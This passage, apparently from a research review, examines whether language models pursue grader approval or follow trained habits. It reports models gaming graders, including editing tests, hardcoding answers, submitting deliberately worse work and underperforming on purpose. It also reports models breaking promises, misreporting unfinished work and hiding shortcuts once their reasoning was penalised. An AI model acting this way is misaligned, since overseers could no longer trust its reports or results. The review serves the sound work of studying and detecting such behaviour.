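In one response, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail unless it used the tool, and planned to make the promise and break it. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

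The copy of the late checkpoint that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise about as often as the checkpoint had before reading any documents. Nearly all of the difference between the two copies came from the one that believed the grader rewarded honesty. This would be expected if the model already assumed that graders reward finished work. However, the honesty documents described situations much like the test, so the model may have recalled them more easily there than it would have elsewhere.

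### Checking the measurement

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so the researchers first checked the method on models where they knew the answer. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, on list comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over the user by 81 points.

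The version trained to please users was harder to identify because it still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b also leaned toward the grader, and the extra training moved the score toward the user on all four sets. The measurement therefore detected the direction of the change, but someone who saw only the final score on those three sets would have wrongly concluded that the model was trained to please the grader.

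A second check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems and rewarded for passing tests. Both had learned to exploit their grader by editing the tests. The table gives the grader gap on list comprehensions in percentage points, averaged across the three opposing parties.

| Model | Original | After learning to exploit its grader |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
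| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and more strongly than Kimi, which fits the measurement. The invented documents did not cover editing tests, so a narrow habit of tampering with tests wouldn't explain why the models also changed their coding style to suit the grader. They seem to have learned something more general from the training.

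This comparison is also good evidence about cause, because it measures the same model before and after a known kind of training. The o3 result also compares earlier and later versions of one model, though it comes from a single training run. Any flaw that made the documents about graders more persuasive than the others should have affected every checkpoint, so it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew.

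### Could something else explain the growing gap?

Better recall of the documents might be the only reason the late checkpoint followed the grader more. In the ten sets of dilemmas, it mentioned the invented preferences in about 11% of the responses with the longest reasoning, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. When the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew. But this check relies on few responses, because it excluded at least 98.9% of the early checkpoint's responses on each set.

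When o3 mentioned anyone's preferences, they were almost always the grader's. In another of the chosen examples, the late checkpoint recalled that graders wanted single quotation marks and used them, without mentioning that OpenAI's leaders wanted double ones. A model that thinks only of the grader may not notice any conflict, whereas one that considers both preferences and follows the grader's is knowingly going against its developer, as the late checkpoint did in the example of the broken promise. The study's definition counts both as reward-seeking.

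Models may also associate coding tasks more strongly with graders than with company leaders, and more so as they learn more about software. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by setting the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so yet. They think the explanation is less likely because the gap also grew on the dilemmas, though those tasks still involved writing code.

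Like Turner, one reader of the study thought that reinforcement learning might strengthen ideas a model already has from ordinary text, where an instruction such as "solve this correctly" sounds like graded schoolwork. This idea concerns how reward-seeking might develop, so it doesn't count against the finding.

The same reader pointed out that it would be odd for a company's leaders to issue strict rules about quotation marks, and that the o3 checkpoints hadn't yet had the safety training that might teach them to put the developer's wishes first. The models may therefore have had little reason to follow the leaders over the grader. That could inflate the gap at every checkpoint, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew, because the comparison was the same each time. The original gpt-oss-120b also leaned toward the grader, even though OpenAI had already given it safety training.

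Finetuning might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, and they didn't compare the models before and after finetuning on a broad range of unrelated prompts. They did repeat one setting five times with different samples of documents, using a smaller model and an earlier version of the method. The rates stayed within six points of each other, which is far too little variation to produce a difference like the one in the promise test.

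### Reasoning about the test itself

What o3 wrote during this training run shows independent signs of the same trend. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge their character doesn't have. Similarly, a model playing an airline's compliance officer metagames if it reasons about how someone will score its report.

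Metagaming increased during the run, both on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no training on alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

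A model can work out what its grader wants and then ignore it, so metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking. On several tests, o3 reasoned more and more about what would earn reward, but its rate of misbehavior ended up close to where it began. Metagaming does show that the model was thinking about graders, which it would need to do to track their approval.

The training that followed had mixed effects. On a test in which o3 could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses at the end of the capabilities run to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether o3 had learned to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight. On an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed (62.1% to 58.3%). On a test where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and o3 deliberately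 underperformed more often.

Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Automated checks followed by human review found it in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, and in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI staff's conversations with Codex, the company's coding assistant. These figures exclude any metagaming that the models didn't write down.

Another test of this run used a toy environment based on the request for an odd or even number. The prompt asked for one kind of number and hinted that the other would earn reward. Across many different wordings, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was in an obscure programming language that it had to decode on its own, so it wasn't just reacting to an obvious cue.

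The late checkpoint still followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, and when warned that people would review its reasoning. That is strange for a model seeking people's approval, and suggests it was pursuing a score. In some responses, though, it decided the warning was a bluff. All these variations also state the reward in the prompt, so they share the weakness that led Højmark and colleagues to use documents instead.

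Readers disagreed about what the toy environment shows about motives. One argued, as in Mallen's honest test, that only a model that wanted reward for its own sake would cheat so openly. A researcher on the project replied that the reasoning was too convoluted to settle this, and that a model at that stage of training might have little reason to think revealing such behaviour would have bad consequences for it.

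### Grader awareness in Claude

Models from another developer, Anthropic, show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of unwritten grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading. They also cite a case from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

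In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) tested whether awareness of a grader affects what a model does. When the internal activity associated with that awareness was suppressed, some of the behaviors that graders rewarded became less common and the model earned less reward, so the awareness was influencing its work. Most of the changes were superficial ones in style and presentation, and there was no obvious increase in serious misbehavior.

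The card describes most of the awareness as a passive belief that someone will grade the work, though the model sometimes seemed to act deliberately to satisfy a grader. The relevant activity was also weaker in ordinary use than in the training environments Anthropic studied, so a released model may be less concerned with graders than it was in training.

### Is this the work of approval training?

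Redwood's two models earned their reward from programs that ran tests, and the o3 run was meant to improve capabilities, not to please people. In the invented documents, the grader is an automated system that scores code. Together, the experiments show that reward can make a model's behaviour follow what it believes its grader wants, but not that RLHF did this to the chatbots people use.

The closest result for a released model is the 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b. That model had been through several kinds of post-training, and without measurements from before each one, we can't tell which was responsible for the gap. The study also doesn't test whether a model tracks the approval of the person it is talking to. The "users" in the documents are a worldwide community of programmers with a collective taste in code, so a chatbot could flatter the person it is talking to and still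 ignore that community's taste. The tasks were mostly short programming problems, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

In earlier work, Anthropic used synthetic documents to teach a model about the supposed biases of RLHF reward models, and trained it to exploit those biases while hiding that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released a replica of this model for other researchers to study. A model can therefore learn to pursue whatever it has been told a proxy for human approval rewards. But the researchers trained it to do so on purpose, so it isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

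## Are these behaviours fixed habits or a pursuit of approval?

Some models adjust their coding style, and even their honesty, to what they believe a grader wants. The flattery and overselling seen in everyday use could work the same way, or they could be habits from training that no longer depend on what anyone wants. A public argument about this began in 2026, when nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, published an essay prompted by reports that models had broken rules, sometimes seriously, to score well in tests.

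He separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", which correspond closely to trained habits and approval-tracking. The two respond differently to new evidence in the conversation. Suppose an assistant keeps mentioning how honest it is being, and a user replies that such remarks make her trust it less. An assistant acting from habit will keep making them, while one pursuing her trust will drop them and try something else, perhaps admitting a small mistake unprompted. A change in behaviour shows pursuit only if the new behaviour serves the same goal as the old one.

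Pursuing approval usually takes some reasoning, since the model has to work out what will succeed with a particular person. But models can do some of their reasoning without writing it down, so changing the conversation and seeing how the model responds is a more reliable test than reading its written reasoning.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The essay's main evidence is the mannerisms of Claude Fable 5. According to nostalgebraist, a user can convince the model that a stylistic trick doesn't work on them. The model can then explain exactly why it doesn't, correctly filling in details the user never mentioned, and still use the trick again.

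He suspects that language models acting as graders are the cause. If a grader applies the same checklist to every reply, and a stock phrase satisfies it, the model never has to adapt its replies to the reader. Whoever wrote the checklist presumably expected users to like what it rewards, but the grader checks only for the phrase, so a user's annoyance doesn't affect the score.

Nostalgebraist had earlier described something similar in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which repeated the same code in several places instead of writing one shared function. After a vague hint, they diagnosed the problem in expert detail, but they wrote shared functions only when he told them to. He guesses that training tasks end before untidy code can cause trouble. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from an AI safety institute, likewise describes agents that ignore instructions not to cheat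 while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

In these cases the model evidently has information about what the user wants, but it may fail to use it while working. A follow-up to the grader-gap study, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, reports that models with too little training on the invented documents could state a grader's preference when asked but didn't recall it during a task. Fable 5 might similarly understand a complaint when discussing it but fail to recall it when writing.

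The model might also be pursuing the approval of someone other than the user. If a grader always rewards a mannerism, a model trying to satisfy that grader should keep using it even if the user keeps objecting. A habit would produce the same replies. Researchers can only tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about the grader, which a user's complaint doesn't do.

### Tasks that look graded

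Nostalgebraist accepts that models pursue reward in some settings. He notes that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on one benchmark that METR, the evaluation organisation that runs it, couldn't give the model a meaningful score. Yet he isn't sure he has ever seen it cheat in his own work, much of which is discussing how to design software. He argues that a model that looked for a hidden grader in every conversation would be nearly useless, because it would waste effort on tricks that can't work there.

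His explanation is that models can tell when a task looks graded. He compares them to a person who did whatever earned marks at school but doesn't look for a marking scheme at work. One of his own teachers made the correct options in multiple-choice tests longer and more detailed, and he sometimes used this when he didn't know the answer. Graded tasks are probably easy to recognise, because their designers want the model to know what counts as success.

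He also describes a comparison, though he hasn't studied it systematically. When he gave Claude models a score after each attempt at a task, they found ways to raise the score that defeated its purpose. When he instead let them read the scoring instructions and asked them to use their own judgement, the results were perhaps slightly worse by the original score but much closer to what he wanted.

A more deliberate experiment is consistent with this. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model then pursued reward at the expense of almost everything else wherever there was a clear grader, but it appeared well behaved in tests without one. The pursuit of reward can therefore be confined to settings that look graded, though the experiment doesn't establish how far this is true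 of released models, whose developers try to keep them from learning to cheat.

### Objections from other researchers and readers

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who worked on both the grader-gap study and OpenAI's study of metagaming, called the essay's thesis "empirically wrong". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a colleague thinks Schoen has probably read more raw model reasoning than anyone else alive. Schoen cited evidence from several models, including the grader gap that Højmark and colleagues measured and the growth in reasoning about graders that OpenAI found in o3 and newer models. He also objected that the essay gives too much weight to one person's experience, when other people often see models exploit tests in routine programming.

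Nostalgebraist replied that he was already convinced that models adapt to what they believe graders want, and that his claim was about which settings bring this out. Schoen found that claim more reasonable, but far weaker than what the essay implies. They now seem to disagree mainly about how often everyday use brings out the pursuit of reward, which neither side's personal experience can settle.

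Schoen and nostalgebraist also explain the models' good behaviour differently. No program can check whether a software design is wise, so nostalgebraist takes Sol's skill at design as a sign that abilities carry over from graded tasks to conversation but gaming doesn't. Schoen thinks Sol may have learned design from graders too, because developers commonly have one model score another's work against a written rubric. Another reader suggested that when rubrics are elaborate and prompts realistic, a model can't easily guess what the grader wants, so the simplest way to earn reward is to do what the user wants. If so, a model could be helpful because it pursues approval, and the absence of cheating would be only weak evidence against that motive.

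Several readers doubted that grading explained these behaviours. One suggested that they depend on how long a model works without supervision. After leaving agents alone with a few hundred test cases, this reader might return hours later to a report of success and find that the agent had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers to 10 others directly into the program. The reader saw little of this when checking in frequently. Another noticed that Claude Sonnet 5 behaved worse the longer it failed to repair a damaged disk, and suspected that bad habits emerge when a model reaches the limit of its ability. Automatically graded training tasks also tend to be long, hard and unsupervised, so everyday observation can't separate these explanations.

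A different objection is that there is no clear line between habit and the pursuit of approval. More varied training could make a habit respond to more features of a situation, until it looked like pursuit. The reader who raised this compared models to toads, whose brains are also built from simple reflexes. An assistant with enough narrow habits, such as praising founders and being blunt with lenders, would adapt to almost every user without representing approval at all.

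The distinction still matters in situations that no learned rule covers. Models are unlikely to have learned a rule for a grader who prefers single quotation marks when OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones, so when o3 followed that grader's preference, it was probably acting on a more general tendency.

### Greenblatt's mixture of motives

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes a middle position. He calls the overselling he sees in Claude models "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to look as if it has done well across many kinds of task, sometimes even when this makes its work worse. But he thinks much of this behaviour, perhaps most, comes from a "kludge of motivations" that happened to perform well in training, rather than from a single idea of success. He doubts that the model is deliberately optimising for appearances, and suspects something closer to subconscious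 drives, which the model then justifies with motivated reasoning.

He blames the problem on training with tasks that graders couldn't check properly. On those tasks, skipping a difficult part without saying so may have earned more reward than trying and visibly failing. He isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers graded all their current training tasks perfectly.

Nostalgebraist reads the same observations as reflexes, because the overselling persists when the user plainly dislikes it. But some of them fit the pursuit of approval better. Greenblatt finds that when an AI reviewer points out missing work, the agent often makes excuses, such as calling the gap a documented limitation or leaving it for future work, and the reviewer often accepts them. The agent is much more responsive when a human user even hints that something needs doing. It is therefore doing more than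 repeating a fixed phrase, though it could have learned separate habits for human and automated messages.

*rl creates split personas* offers a rival account, in which training produces different characters for different settings. A commenter reported that agents answer honestly when asked, in the middle of cheating, whether they are doing what they should. The reply was that this question is unlike anything in the tasks where cheating was rewarded, so it brings out a character with no reason to lie. On this account, an agent's admission is weak evidence of what was driving it a moment earlier.

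### Suppressing the thought of a grader

Anthropic has come closest to testing the mannerisms themselves, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released model and recorded its internal activity as it read "The Assistant is writing code:" and then longer versions of the phrase. One added that the assistant was in training and would be graded. Two others added that it was exploiting a language model acting as its judge. Subtracting the activity recorded for the plain phrase from the activity recorded for a longer version leaves a pattern, called a vector, that roughly represents being graded.

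The researchers then suppressed each of the three vectors throughout the network while the model worked on coding tasks from its training, keeping the change small enough that the quality of its output barely suffered. They had chosen tasks where the model was at high risk of exploiting a grader, and they counted three habits in what it wrote to the user:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
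- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three habits became less common, and the model's reward fell most when the researchers suppressed the most narrowly targeted vector. They saw little change in the substance of its solutions, but they didn't measure this.

Schoen's side can argue from this that the mannerisms are not entirely automatic, because they depend partly on the model representing a grader, which a fixed reflex wouldn't need. Nostalgebraist points out that the model in this experiment just seemed to care less about its judge. A model in pursuit of approval would look for a new way to please the judge if it learned that the judge's tastes had changed, and this model didn't. He adds that the model may have learned from its training text to associate such phrases with models that exploit their graders, in which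 case suppressing one idea could weaken the other.

The experiment doesn't show whether these behaviours are fixed habits or a pursuit of approval, because it weakened the model's thought of a grader without changing what the grader wanted. A habit triggered whenever a task looks graded would give the same result as an attempt to please the grader.

A further test slightly supports the habit explanation. Anthropic rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, and the three mannerisms became less common even though the model's awareness of a grader fell only modestly. Something else in the original prompts must therefore have been triggering them too. Grader awareness is also lower in ordinary use, so if the mannerisms still appear there, it is probably not the main thing sustaining them.

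### Which behaviours have researchers tested?

Meta's tests with user profiles showed that flattery varies with the user, but this could come from either a habit of echoing the user or an attempt to please. Telling them apart would require testing users who state a view and want to hear what is wrong with it, because a model trying to please them would criticise the view instead of echoing it. The main sycophancy studies don't isolate that case.

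Few experiments have tested whether overconfidence is a fixed habit or a pursuit of approval. The reward experiments by Leng and colleagues help show where overconfidence comes from, but not whether it changes with the listener. In one small example that looks like habit, DeepSeek-V3 kept inventing a birthday after being told to answer only if it knew. Another example looks more like pursuit of approval. In the discussion of *rl creates split personas*, a ghostwriter of business presentations reports that Claude adds caveats, then removes them and exaggerates when told that the client wants a more positive version. However, the ghostwriter asked for those changes, so Claude may only have been following instructions.

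There is more evidence on overselling and related dishonesty, but it is mixed. The clearest sign that models pursue approval is that the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise far more often when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 deliberately impossible computer tasks, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. The model sometimes wrote the missing email and sent it, but did so less often when its instructions discouraged such workarounds.

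Two cases from the same system card suggest different answers. In one, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively. It made a single search, declared that nothing was relevant and stopped. A tool that translates internal activity into words suggested that the model was acting as though it had almost run out of room for text, although a counter showed 2.43 million tokens (pieces of words) remaining. That looks like a habit from tighter conditions. In the other, Mythos 5 found the finished solution in a project's history, used it and left this out of its report. The tool's translation described reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice" and not like matching the grader, which suggests that the model had an audience in mind. The tool's translations are sometimes made up, so neither case is firm evidence.

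No one has tested whether models adjust their kind ratings of their own work to please the person asking. The experiments on self-attribution bias didn't vary which rating would please that person. The closest observation comes from Greenblatt, who reports that agents sometimes have another copy of the model review their work and give that copy instructions that lead to a milder review. He tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to play down problems.

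### What difference does it make to a user?

A fixed habit and a pursuit of approval both bias the output, but a user can correct for a habit more easily. Suppose a business plan deserves 5 out of 10. An assistant that habitually adds two points to every plan gives it 7, and anyone who has noticed the pattern can subtract the two. The assistant's ranking of several plans is still right. Suppose another assistant adds three points for hopeful founders and takes one off for sceptical investors. The founder hears 8 and the investor hears 4. Neither can correct the score without knowing how the assistant has judged them, and they may not discover the problem unless they compare answers.

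Real habits are seldom this uniform. For example, self-attribution bias raised GPT-5's ratings most for failing code. So a habit can be predictable and still destroy the information a user needs.

The remedies differ too. Complaining about a habit may achieve little, as nostalgebraist found, but users can learn to ignore a stock phrase. If a model is pursuing approval, it helps to hide the answer the user wants, for example by asking about a plan without saying who wrote it. This also works against a habit of echoing the user, so users don't need to know which is the cause. Asking for honesty is less reliable, because a model pursuing approval may offer whatever criticism sounds honest.

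Better incentives can redirect a pursuit of approval, which is one advantage it has over a fixed habit. A model that seeks approval has a reason to be candid if it believes that its grader rewards candour. But the user is usually not the grader, and *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that a model might learn which qualities graders check in each kind of task and show them only in the tasks where graders check for them. Such a model might admit mistakes in its code, where it expects a check, but hide them in a market report that it expects nobody to verify.

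## How could a model be tested for a stake?

Researchers have mostly studied flattery, overconfidence and lenient self-ratings separately, on different models, so it is hard to tell how much of any one model's bias is habit and how much depends on what it predicts will get its outputs accepted. A sequence of tests on a single model could separate the two, and researchers have already tried most of the individual tests.

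Suppose the bias being tested is a model's leniency towards its own code. Testers have the model write programs, keep the ones that fail automated tests, and ask the model to rate each of these out of 10. Because automated tests identify the faulty code, the result doesn't depend on a human or model grader who might overlook the same mistakes.

### Compare copies with different training

The leniency is a selection effect if approval training caused it. Comparing checkpoints from before and after approval training is a rough way to check, but any further training might have produced the same change.

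A better comparison starts with one model that has learned from example answers and trains three copies of it on the same prompts. The first copy imitates more examples, the second is rewarded by a reward model built on people's preferences, and the third is rewarded by a program that runs tests. If only the second copy becomes more lenient, approval is the likely cause. If the second and third both become more lenient, the cause is probably reward in general. People should write the examples, because text from commercial chatbots may pass on the effects of their approval training.

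Leaving out the copy with program-checked reward would be a mistake, because OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during a stage that rewarded checkable results. Anyone who compared only the base and final models could easily have attributed the rise to training on approval. Imitation can also matter a great deal. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* argues that supervised finetuning (SFT), or training on example answers, is important in Google's models. The paper's measures include how often a model cheats when asked to speed up an algorithm.

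Testers may also want to know what happened during a training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework could help show whether training rewards leniency directly or rewards something that tends to come with it, such as a confident tone.

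The test needs more than one copy of each kind of model, because chance affects how training turns out. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, using one of two follow-up questions in each run. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The copies all ended up somewhat different, and included a "Party loyalist" and one that called its own drafts perfect. Zhong calls this a toy project, and letting a model set its own reward probably makes training unusually unstable, but ordinary training also varies from run to run.

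### Change the apparent author

To check whether the model is lenient towards all code or favours its own, testers can ask it to rate the same failing program in its own turn and in the user's turn, as in the experiments on self-attribution bias. A higher rating in its own turn shows that the model is more lenient towards its own work, but not whether this is a habit or an attempt to win acceptance.

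A model that flatters users may overrate their programs, which would hide some of its leniency towards its own. Testers should therefore also present the program as a file of unknown origin. They should include programs that pass their tests, to see whether the model can still tell its good work from its bad.

Two small pilots by Guey and Bougault show how much the results depend on the test's design. In the first, they told models that a draft was either the model's own or another AI's, and offered several corrections to each draft. Models accepted 44.3% of good corrections to drafts labeled as their own and 43.5% for those labeled as another AI's. In about half of the rejections, the model said the correction was redundant because another one already dealt with the problem. The second pilot used 27 drafts with one correction each, and the models that wrote the drafts judged the corrections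 in the original conversation. Acceptance rose to 84.0%, both for these models and for fresh ones.

In the second pilot, models also seemed slightly harsher on their own work, but this pattern did not appear in the main experiment. To keep differences in strictness from distorting the comparison, Guey and Bougault recommend having every model except the one that wrote the draft judge it. Testers could also give the draft back to the model that wrote it in a new conversation, so that both judgements come from the same model.

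### Change what the model believes will win acceptance

Testers can find out whether a model's leniency towards its own work is a habit or depends on what wins approval by teaching two copies of the model opposite beliefs about graders. One copy learns that graders accept work when its author rates it highly, and the other learns that they accept work when its author points out the faults. If the first copy then rates its own failing programs more generously and the second rates them more harshly, the model is tracking approval. If both give the same ratings, the leniency is probably a habit.

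The model's beliefs about the grader should come from training on invented documents rather than from a prompt, as in the grader-gap study. Testers also need to check that the model recalls those beliefs while it is rating code. Otherwise, a failure to recall them could be mistaken for a habit.

In an older experiment that Højmark and colleagues mention, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right. While the coin stays there, running right and seeking the coin look the same, so researchers have to move the coin to tell them apart. Teaching models opposite beliefs about what earns approval similarly tests whether they seek approval or only repeat behavior that earned it in training.

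Counting a model's bad behaviour would not be a good test of whether it has a stake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can cheat by following a narrow rule, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering what its grader wants. A model that does consider what its grader wants may behave perfectly if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

### Put a price on acceptance

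A model might track approval only when it doesn't have to give up anything else to do so. Testers can measure how much weight it gives to acceptance by making acceptance conflict with something the model otherwise does reliably.

Suppose a model normally warns users about code that exposes passwords. Testers could plant this flaw in a program and teach different copies of the model that an approving review has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of getting the program accepted. If warnings become rarer as the chance rises, the model is giving up security for acceptance, and the results show roughly how much it gives up for a higher chance. If the model were following a fixed habit, its reviews would be the same at all three levels. The promise test on o3 was a simpler version, in which the grader rewarded finished work and the model could satisfy it only by being dishonest.

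Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests estimating what a model wants by offering it real choices. Developers would let the model choose between a guaranteed reward, such as a high score, and a gamble on something it wants more. They would adjust the reward until the model no longer prefers the gamble.

An informal test with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why testing for a stake is hard. In two conversations, Claude could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It reluctantly chose the donation in one conversation and declined to choose in the other. Both times it denied having preferences of this kind. The denials could be true, but training could also have taught it to make them. A model's behavior on ordinary tasks, when it doesn't know anyone is studying its preferences,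 would be better evidence.

### Remove the payoff

If the model rates leniently to win acceptance, it should be less lenient when its ratings don't affect acceptance. Testers could teach one copy that graders use its ratings to decide which programs to accept, and teach another that nobody uses its ratings. The table gives invented average ratings for the same failing programs, with two possible results for the second copy.

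| What the model believes | Rating as its own | Rating as the user's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its ratings count | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Its ratings don't count: habit | 6.9 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Its ratings don't count: approval-tracking | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 |

What matters is how much the difference shrinks when the ratings stop counting. If the bias is a habit, it hardly shrinks:

$$(7.0 - 5.2) - (6.9 - 5.2) = 0.1$$

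If the model is tracking acceptance, it shrinks a lot:

$$(7.0 - 5.2) - (5.6 - 5.2) = 1.4$$

In the second case, about 78% of the bias depends on the belief that ratings count. The remaining 0.4 points look like habit, though some of that might come from the model doubting that its ratings are really unused. Subtracting the user's ratings matters because a model might rate everything differently when nothing depends on the result.

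### How many judgements would this take?

Guey and Bougault's main experiment, with 85 drafts, was too small to show whether the gap between rejection rates of about 15% for authors and 20% for fresh models was real. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard approximation for the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

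Researchers commonly test at the 5% level, which means that they accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. This makes $z_{\alpha/2}$ equal to 1.96. They also commonly aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist, which makes $z_\beta$ equal to 0.84. For rates of 15% and 20%,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.1275 + 0.16)}{0.05^2} \approx 900$$

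The judgements have to be independent. Guey and Bougault ran each decision three times, but three decisions about one draft don't count as three drafts. Having both judges consider the same drafts saved some work, because it cancels out some of the differences between drafts. Judging by the width of their confidence interval, they would have needed about 420 drafts, roughly five times as many as they had, for 80% power to detect a five-point difference.

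Testers need more data to establish a habit than to detect approval-tracking. Suppose individual ratings in the invented example have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 64 ratings for each of the four combinations of belief and author, testers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1.4 points. But if they found a change of 0.1, the margin of error would be about 1 point. The true change could then be as large as 1.1 points, so more than half of the 1.8-point bias could still depend on acceptance. With 500 ratings per combination, the margin falls to about 0.35 points.

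### Rewarding confessions

Developers have also begun to change how training rewards honesty, though mainly to make models more honest or easier to monitor. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of one such method, which trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, OpenAI tested confessions on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. After answering, the model is asked to write a separate report that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, including implied ones, and assesses whether it followed them. A grader scores this report only for honesty. OpenAI compares this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained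 from the offence.

The separation should help, but it might fail when flaws are hard to find. Suppose that a flawed program earns 1 point because its grader misses the flaw, and that a report accepted as honest earns another point. A model that admits the flaw gets 2 points. A model that reports no problems gets 1 point for the program, and another for the report unless the second grader catches the lie. If the second grader catches it with probability $q$, the model's average reward is $2 - q$. Honesty therefore earns $q$ points more on average, and $q$ is very small when the flaw is hard to find.

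A comment in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* makes much the same objection. It says that confessing honestly is probably the easiest option for today's models but is unlikely to remain so. When a model reports that everything is fine, checking the report can be as hard as checking the original answer. The method may still help with models that can't yet predict which lies would go undetected.

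Confessions could also help diagnose overselling. If a model claims success in its normal report but describes the missing work in its confession, it probably had the information to write an accurate report. However, as with any admission after the fact, the model may have noticed the missing work only when it looked again. A confession also doesn't show that the model wrote the normal report to win approval.

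### When admitting a shortcut costs reward

A training run at Google accidentally penalized confessions. Its penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering, so mentioning a shortcut could cost the model reward. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

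Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less. The penalised run was small and not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

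Someone who measured shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. A test for a stake should therefore rely on what the model does, checked by a program where possible. Google's result may be only a selection effect, since reasoning that mentioned shortcuts earned less reward and so became rarer. It doesn't show that the model knew about the penalty or was trying to hide anything.

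Grading a model's reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI found that some of its graders could see models' reasoning during training, but its analysis includes evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. However, letting a grader see the reasoning is different from directly penalising a model for what it writes there.

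### Guaranteeing a high score

If a model does sloppy or dishonest work to get a high score, developers could promise it one whatever it does. Redwood Research calls this satiation and compares it to feeding someone who might otherwise steal food. Developers give up almost nothing by granting a high score, and a model that no longer has to earn it might focus more on doing the work properly. It might also try less hard. If the model has a more dangerous goal as well, satiation could leave it freer to pursue that goal.

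Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a mild, easily satisfied desire to score well before reinforcement learning begins. If flawed graders then rewarded cheating, training might strengthen this desire instead of a worse one, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam. After release, developers would satisfy the desire by guaranteeing a good score.

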